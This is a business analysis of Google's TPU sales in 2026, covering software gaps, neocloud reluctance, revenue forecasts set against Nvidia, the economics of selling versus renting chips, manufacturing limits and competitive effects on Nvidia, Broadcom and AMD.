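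A model that runs on a TPU may still run slowly, often because of its shape. Ironwood multiplies matrices on a grid of 256 by 256 units and fills any unused part with zeros. Language models relate each token to the others in a step called attention, which they divide into "heads" of a fixed width. Meta's Llama 3 8B has heads 128 numbers wide, so its attention step can use at most half of the grid. OpenAI's gpt-oss has heads 64 wide and can use only a quarter. Nvidia's GPUs work in smaller blocks and lose very little at either width. Simpson's team also says that changing one word in the code won't bring peak speed, because developers often shape their models to suit GPUs.

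Ibarra and colleagues estimate that tuning a model with convenient shapes takes weeks. A model with awkward shapes first needs new kernels, the small programs that carry out individual operations on the chip. Companies that have written their own kernels for Nvidia's GPUs also need TPU versions. Developers can write TPU kernels in Pallas, Google's language for them, or in Helion, from the PyTorch project.

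LMSYS's *Optimizing Ling-2.6-1T on TPU with SGLang-JAX* (2026) shows how much a kernel can matter. Ling is a trillion-parameter model divided into many "experts", only some of which it uses for each token. Moving data between the chips that held the experts slowed it down. The engineers wrote a Pallas kernel that moves the data while the chips calculate, which cut the time for this part of prompt processing from 5.16 to 2.42 milliseconds per layer. With the new kernel, 16 Ironwood chips produced 1.29 to 1.77 times as much output as 16 Nvidia H200s, which are a generation older than Blackwell. The engineers used the older JAX engine, but TorchTPU can use Pallas kernels too.

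Some features that make serving cheaper were also missing when SemiAnalysis ran its test. One was the ability to process prompts and generate answers on separate groups of chips, which helped Nvidia's GB300 in that comparison. This requires the first group to quickly pass its stored results, known as the KV cache, to the second. In November 2026 Google released TPU Sync, an open-source library for moving this data between TPUs, ordinary memory and storage, according to InfoQ's *Google Open-Sources TPU Sync for KV Cache and Weight Transfer on TPUs* (2026). The library supplies a necessary part, but only a new test can show whether TPUs have caught up. Ibarra and colleagues also wanted better support for speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens and the large model checks them at once.

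Owners may have more trouble than renters fixing problems. Patel and colleagues complained in November 2025 that Google kept the TPU version of XLA and the software that runs programs on the chips closed and poorly documented, so users couldn't work out why their code failed. TorchTPU is open source, but it sits above those layers. The guide to vLLM for TorchTPU also begins with instructions for new users to set up a TPU in Google's cloud, which don't help customers with TPUs in their own data centers.

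Support for new models is still the clearest gap. The developers aim by 2027 to have new open models running on TPUs the day they are released. Until then, a company that always wants to run the latest open model will usually be safer with Nvidia.

### Why the neoclouds declined

Neoclouds, the younger companies that rent out AI chips, already have the power, cooling and technicians that most TPU buyers would need to arrange. Google talked to CoreWeave and Crusoe in 2025 about hosting TPUs alongside their GPUs, but the talks led to little, according to The Information. In April 2026, the same week Google confirmed its hardware sales, executives of Nebius, Lambda and CoreWeave said they had no plans to adopt TPUs soon.

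Marc Boroditsky, the chief revenue officer of Nebius, said that 99% of the demand his company sees is for Nvidia's GPUs. The few who ask about TPUs are often former Google employees, he said, and they do "not make a market". Nick Robbins, a vice president at CoreWeave, argued that even if Nvidia's share of demand fell from 99% to 90%, investing in the other 10% would still be hard to justify. He also pointed out that the largest users of TPUs, including Anthropic and Meta, are among the largest buyers of GPUs.

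The 99% figure probably understates interest in TPUs, because a customer who wants them has little reason to ask a company that offers only Nvidia's chips. But Robbins's argument doesn't depend on the exact number. Nvidia's claim about fungibility means in practice that a neocloud, which may have to find new tenants for its machines several times during their working lives, will find them faster for GPUs.

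The companies also have strong ties to Nvidia, which is their main supplier, an investor in them and in some cases a major customer. Lambda's chief financial officer, Chuck Fisher, said "We bleed green at Lambda", a reference to Nvidia's color. Patel and colleagues say that neoclouds with Nvidia as an investor treat TPUs, AMD's GPUs and even some rival network switches as off limits. They expected these companies to have to choose between hosting TPUs and getting early supplies of Nvidia's Rubin systems. It is impossible to tell from the executives' remarks how much of their reluctance comes from customers and how much from Nvidia, since both discourage them from hosting TPUs.

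Google has had to create the kind of market for TPUs that Nvidia already had for its chips. For Anthropic's TPUs, it turned to Fluidstack, a newcomer, and guaranteed billions of dollars in leases and debt. The Information reported that an unnamed investment firm had signed a deal with Google to finance a jointly owned company that would rent out TPUs.

In July 2026 Google was stepping up its efforts to win over neoclouds that had built their businesses around Nvidia, according to *Google reportedly ramps up TPU push to court Nvidia-backed cloud providers* (Chen, 2026). The two outside providers named by late October were Oracle and Crux AI, neither of which was among the three that had declined. Boroditsky left room for a change and expects AI computing to become varied, as the market for ordinary processors did. Several companies are developing software that would let customers use different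 chips more easily.

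## How much of the accelerator market is at stake

Nick Robbins of CoreWeave argued that 10% of demand was too little for a neocloud to invest in. Google Cloud's executives had reportedly set their goal at the same percentage of Nvidia's revenue. The dollar value of 10% has changed a great deal since then.

### The 10% goal in dollars

When The Information wrote about the goal, Nvidia had just reported revenue of $57.0 billion for the quarter ended October 2025. A year later, it reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion. Its data center business, the part that competes with TPUs, accounted for $107.6 billion of that, up 110%. The table multiplies each quarter's revenue by four to get a yearly rate.

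| Nvidia's revenue | Quarter | Yearly rate | 10% of yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, quarter to October 2025 | $57.0 billion | $228 billion | $23 billion |
| Data center, quarter to October 2025 | $51.2 billion | $205 billion | $20 billion |
| Total, quarter to October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $463 billion | $46 billion |
| Data center, quarter to October 2026 | $107.6 billion | $430 billion | $43 billion |

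To reach the same share, Google would therefore need twice the sales it would have needed when the executives spoke, and that amount is still growing. *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from customers beyond hyperscalers* (Estrada, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Nvidia forecast a 70% rise in sales for fiscal 2028, which covers almost the same months as calendar 2027. Nvidia is on course for sales of about $400 billion to $440 billion in fiscal 2027. A 70% rise would bring that to roughly $680 billion to $750 billion, so 10% would be around $70 billion.

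It is unclear whether the executives meant to count TPU rentals. If they did, Google is much closer to the goal, because most of its TPU customers rent. The figures below cover only system sales, which are fairer to compare with those of a company that mainly sells hardware.

### Morgan Stanley's forecast and Alphabet's figures

In August 2026 a Morgan Stanley team led by Brian Nowak forecast that Google would earn $84 billion from TPU sales in 2027 and $108 billion in 2028. The team expected Google to sell enough TPUs to draw 0.3 gigawatts of power in the second half of 2026, 3.2 in 2027 and 4.2 in 2028.

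金融界's *AI推理时代，TPU需求炸裂式扩张* (2026), from a Chinese financial site, quotes the research note as raising Morgan Stanley's assumed price from $20 billion to $27 billion per gigawatt and its margin from 20% to 30%. IEEE ComSoc's shorter quotation of Nowak, "to $27 billion selling at a 30% gross margin", makes the price read like a yearly total. Morgan Stanley raised both figures after press reports that Google had committed to supply about one million TPUs for about $35 billion. The team put those TPUs at 1.3 gigawatts, which works out to $27 billion per gigawatt. At that price 3.2 gigawatts would cost $86 billion, close to the forecast.

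The new price therefore depends heavily on one reported deal, although Morgan Stanley also saw support for it in Google's expanded agreement with chip designer Marvell. At the old price, the same 3.2 gigawatts would bring in only $64 billion.

Another firm, Evercore ISI, expects $75 billion of sales to outside customers in 2027 and $113 billion in 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Evercore Sees Google TPU Sales Reaching $113 Billion in 2028* (2026). If these forecasts and Nvidia's own are right, Google's TPU sales will equal 10% to 12% of Nvidia's revenue in 2027. That would meet the goal, but the two firms' agreement only weakly confirms the forecasts because they probably used much the same public information.

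Alphabet has not published a sales figure to check them against. Its backlog rose from $462 billion at the end of March to $514 billion in June and $567.7 billion in September. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reports that $16.8 billion of the September figure comes from one customer, Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google is a minority owner. Kurian has spoken of selling TPUs through a joint venture with Blackstone, so Crux AI is very likely that venture.

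Hardware orders of $84 billion would make up about 15% of the backlog. That would fit Ashkenazi's statement that ordinary cloud contracts are the majority, but so would a much smaller amount. The forecast for late 2026, which implies about $8 billion of sales over two quarters, is also plausible. If half of those sales fell in the third quarter, Google Cloud's other revenue still grew about 76% from a year earlier.

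The 2027 results should settle the matter even if Alphabet never reports TPU sales separately. Sales of $84 billion a year would average $21 billion a quarter, about two-thirds of Google Cloud's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. They should also lower Google Cloud's operating margin, which was 36% that quarter, since Morgan Stanley expects a gross margin of only 30% on hardware. Google's management warned in July that TPU sales would put short-term pressure on cloud margins, according to the call summary in *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*.

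### Selling a TPU or renting it out

The same summary reports that Google would temporarily use other companies' computing capacity to serve large customers, despite the higher short-term cost. It seems odd for a company that needs outside capacity to sell its own machines. Whether Google loses money by selling them depends on how much a chip earns when sold compared with when Google keeps it.

Patel and colleagues estimated that Anthropic's rental of 600,000 TPUs was worth $42 billion to Google, or $70,000 per chip. Over five years, the length of most of Google's infrastructure contracts, that would be $14,000 per chip each year. The best guide to the sale price is the reported $35 billion deal, at $35,000 per chip. At a 30% margin, each chip would cost Google $24,500, and Google would make $10,500 on it.

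If Google rents out the same chip instead, it has $45,500 left after paying for the chip, and from that it has to pay for the building, electricity, cooling and staff. Renting earns more than selling as long as those costs stay below $35,000 over the five years, or $7,000 a year. A chip that draws 1.3 kilowatts uses about $1,100 of electricity a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, which leaves almost $6,000 for everything else. So renting is probably more profitable wherever Google has room and power for the chip.

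This comparison is rough because the rent and the sale price come from different deals and perhaps different generations of TPU. Customers also pay rent over time and may run out of money before the contract ends.

The answer changes if Google has chips but no power for them. A chip in storage earns no rent, so the $10,500 from selling it is a clear gain. *Google scales TPU systems to 1 million chips* (Lin, 2026) reports that Google discussed this power limit at a chip industry conference in Taiwan in September 2026. But if chips are scarcer than power, every sale takes a TPU away from a cloud customer or from Google's own researchers. Google hasn't said which shortage is worse, and that may vary by month or region.

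Sales also bring in cash sooner, which would help Google. Alphabet's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was minus $9.07 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and the company plans to spend more than $300 billion on capital projects in 2027 (Wheatley, 2026, *Alphabet's stock sinks after shocking investors with top-and-bottom line miss*). But even $84 billion of TPU sales would produce about $25 billion of gross profit, less than a tenth of that spending.

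Google can also keep some of the risk after a sale. Patel and colleagues explain that AI chips are useful for four or five years, while a large data center lease usually lasts 15 years or more. Data center owners and their lenders worry that a young company won't be able to pay for that long, so Google promises to pay if it can't. Google made this promise for Fluidstack, which hosts Anthropic's TPUs. Rijo reports that Alphabet's guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment reached $98.5 billion by the end of September.

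### How many TPUs Google can make

GF Securities, a Chinese brokerage, expects TPU shipments to rise from 2.85 million in 2025 to 4.5 million in 2026 and 8.84 million in 2027 (Duprey, 2026, *Google TPU Volume Could Triple to 8.8 Million by 2027*). Morgan Stanley's forecast of 3.2 gigawatts for 2027 equals about 2.5 million TPUs at 1.3 kilowatts per chip. On these forecasts, Google would sell more than a quarter of its output in 2027, up from about 5% in 2026.

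That would still leave Google with about 6.4 million new TPUs to use or rent out in 2027, about 50% more than in 2026. So Google can put its own models first and still sell as many TPUs as Morgan Stanley expects, provided production nearly doubles. If production falls short, Pichai's stated priorities suggest that outside buyers will be among the first to wait.

Some forecasts for 2028 are higher still. TechSpot's *Google plans to produce up to 15 million AI chips by 2028* (2026) puts that volume in the same range as Nvidia's projected shipments. Chip counts make Google look closer to Nvidia than it is, because one Rubin GPU has about five times the peak 4-bit speed of a TPU 8i and would probably cost more.

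Both companies rely on TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, and its advanced packaging, known as CoWoS. This process mounts a processor and its stacks of fast memory side by side on a shared base, so that data can move quickly between them. The memory is also a bottleneck, because three companies make most of it. A shortage of either packaging or memory holds up the whole machine.

Nvidia raised its supply commitments from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Google may therefore find it harder to compete with Nvidia for factory capacity than for customers.

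Google has two possible ways around TSMC's packaging. It could use Intel's factories, which an analyst thinks it may need to reach its 2028 volumes, according to *Google could build more AI accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028* (Shilov, 2026). It also plans a TPU that does without CoWoS and keeps fast memory on the processor itself. Morgan Stanley expects early production of this chip in 2027 and full production by 2028, according to *Google's 'Frozen V2' TPU hardwires SRAM onto silicon* (Zafar, 2026). The chip is for Gemini, so it would help outside buyers only by freeing packaging capacity for other TPUs. Neither option is likely to raise 2027 sales much.

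### Whether demand reaches beyond the AI labs

Morgan Stanley's forecasts are believable only if AI labs and large cloud companies, rather than banks and trading firms, do most of the buying. At $35,000 per chip, a rack of 64 TPUs costs about $2.2 million. A bank that bought 100 racks would spend $224 million, and Google would need 375 such banks to reach $84 billion in sales in a year.

The known details of the contracts point the same way. Patel and colleagues estimated that Anthropic's rental alone accounted for $42 billion of the $49 billion that Google Cloud added to its backlog in the third quarter of 2025. The reported order for a million TPUs would be about 40% of Morgan Stanley's 2027 forecast if Google delivered all of it that year. Crux AI and Oracle may bring in many smaller customers, but they could also rent most of their TPUs to the same few labs. Google also owns part of Crux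 AI, so Crux AI's $16.8 billion contract is weaker evidence of demand than an order from an unrelated company.

Relying on a few labs is risky for Google because they prefer to have several suppliers. Anthropic has reportedly discussed renting Microsoft's AI chips, and OpenAI is designing its own with Broadcom, according to IEEE ComSoc. A lab that wanted TPUs partly to depend less on Nvidia won't want to depend on Google either. Google also owns shares in Anthropic. If Anthropic got into financial trouble, Google could lose a customer and much of its investment at once, and might have to pay the data center rent it has guaranteed.

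Nvidia's customers are more varied. In the quarter to October 2026 it earned $60.1 billion from hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, and $47.5 billion from its other data center customers. Sales to these other customers had almost tripled in a year. They include governments and ordinary companies, but also neoclouds, which rent many of their GPUs to AI labs.

Nvidia therefore depends on the labs more than these figures suggest. Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, said in August that venture capital funding for AI had passed $400 billion in the first half of 2026, and that about 70% of such funding goes to computing. She cited this as evidence of strong demand, but it also means that a fall in funding would hurt both Nvidia and Google. Nvidia would be less exposed because it has more customers.

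Alphabet could answer much of this by reporting what share of TPU system sales goes to its largest customers. Until it does, repeat orders from named banks, manufacturers or governments would be the best sign of wider demand. Many companies renting a few TPUs each would be weak evidence of sales.

### Whether TPUs have made Nvidia's GPUs cheaper

TPUs could cost Nvidia money even if Google sold very few. Patel and colleagues estimate that OpenAI saved about 30% on its Nvidia GPUs without using any TPUs. A 10% price cut across Nvidia's data center business would reduce its revenue by about $43 billion a year at the current rate, as much as losing a tenth of its sales. The price cut would hurt profits more than the lost sales would, because Nvidia would still have to pay to make all the chips.

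The saving depends on how one counts Nvidia's investment in its customer. Suppose a lab buys $100 billion of GPUs and Nvidia invests $30 billion in the lab in exchange for shares. The lab spends $70 billion of its other money, and its discount is $30 billion minus the value of the shares. If the shares are worth $30 billion, there is no discount, and the lab's existing owners have paid part of the bill by giving up some of the company. The discount is 10% if the shares are worth $20 billion, and reaches 30% only if they are worthless.

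The lab may still be better off than it looks from these numbers. Cash from Nvidia lets it buy chips sooner, and other investors might have demanded more shares for the same money. This makes the investment valuable to the lab without making the GPUs 30% cheaper.

Nvidia had reasons to invest in OpenAI other than competition from TPUs, such as securing future orders and discouraging OpenAI from turning to AMD or to its own chips. Some critics argue that Nvidia is simply lending its customers the money to buy its products. Patel and colleagues reject that view and argue that Nvidia invests to avoid cutting prices, but the OpenAI investment fits both explanations about equally well.

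Nvidia's gross margin rose from 73.4% to 74.8% in the year to October 2026, so there is no sign of general price cuts. But discounts given through investments wouldn't lower the margin. Nvidia expects its margin to fall to between 71% and 72% in the following quarter. Discounts could be one cause, but so could the cost of starting production of Rubin or more expensive memory.

Google's TPU prices seem to be going up, which weakens buyers' threat to switch to TPUs. Anthropic's 2025 purchase came to about $25,000 per TPU, compared with $35,000 in the deal reported in 2026, although the later price may be for a newer chip. Buyers also have less bargaining power if they can't get enough TPUs.

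The possibility of buying TPUs probably helped the largest labs get better terms from Nvidia. The 30% figure is best read as an upper limit on the discount, and a bank with no TPU engineers can infer almost nothing from it about the price it could negotiate. Better evidence would come from comparing Nvidia's offers to labs that can run their models on TPUs with its offers to similar labs that can't.

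### Broadcom, AMD and Google's purchases from Nvidia

Broadcom, Google's longtime partner on TPUs, gains from the sales, but its share of the work may shrink. Google's expanded agreement with Marvell covers AI accelerators as well as storage and memory controllers. The deal could bring Marvell up to about $120 billion by its 2033 fiscal year, according to 金融界, which sees it as a way for Google to rely less on Broadcom. Broadcom is partly protected because it also helps Meta and OpenAI design their own chips, so it would still get work from Meta if Meta chose those chips over TPUs.

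AMD may have more to lose than Nvidia in the short term. Many large buyers want a second supplier, and AMD has been the obvious choice because it also sells GPUs. TPUs now compete for that role. So far, customers are taking both. Oracle planned to start with 50,000 of AMD's MI450 chips in 2026 and is due to offer TPUs in 2027. Meta rents TPUs and has ordered a gigawatt of MI450s. AMD also sells the host processors for TPU 8tx, though they are a small part of the system's value.

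Google remains a large customer of Nvidia because many of its own cloud customers want GPUs. Google Cloud was among the first to receive Nvidia's Rubin systems. Nvidia could send its newest chips to Google's competitors first, but it would risk driving a major customer further toward TPUs. Google, in turn, can't push its cloud customers onto TPUs without losing some of them to Amazon, Microsoft or CoreWeave.

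Google and Nvidia also compete in software. In November 2026 Nvidia announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face, the site whose 5,000 most popular models Google had used to check TorchTPU. If the purchase goes through, Google would depend on a competitor's site to reach many of the developers it wants to win over.
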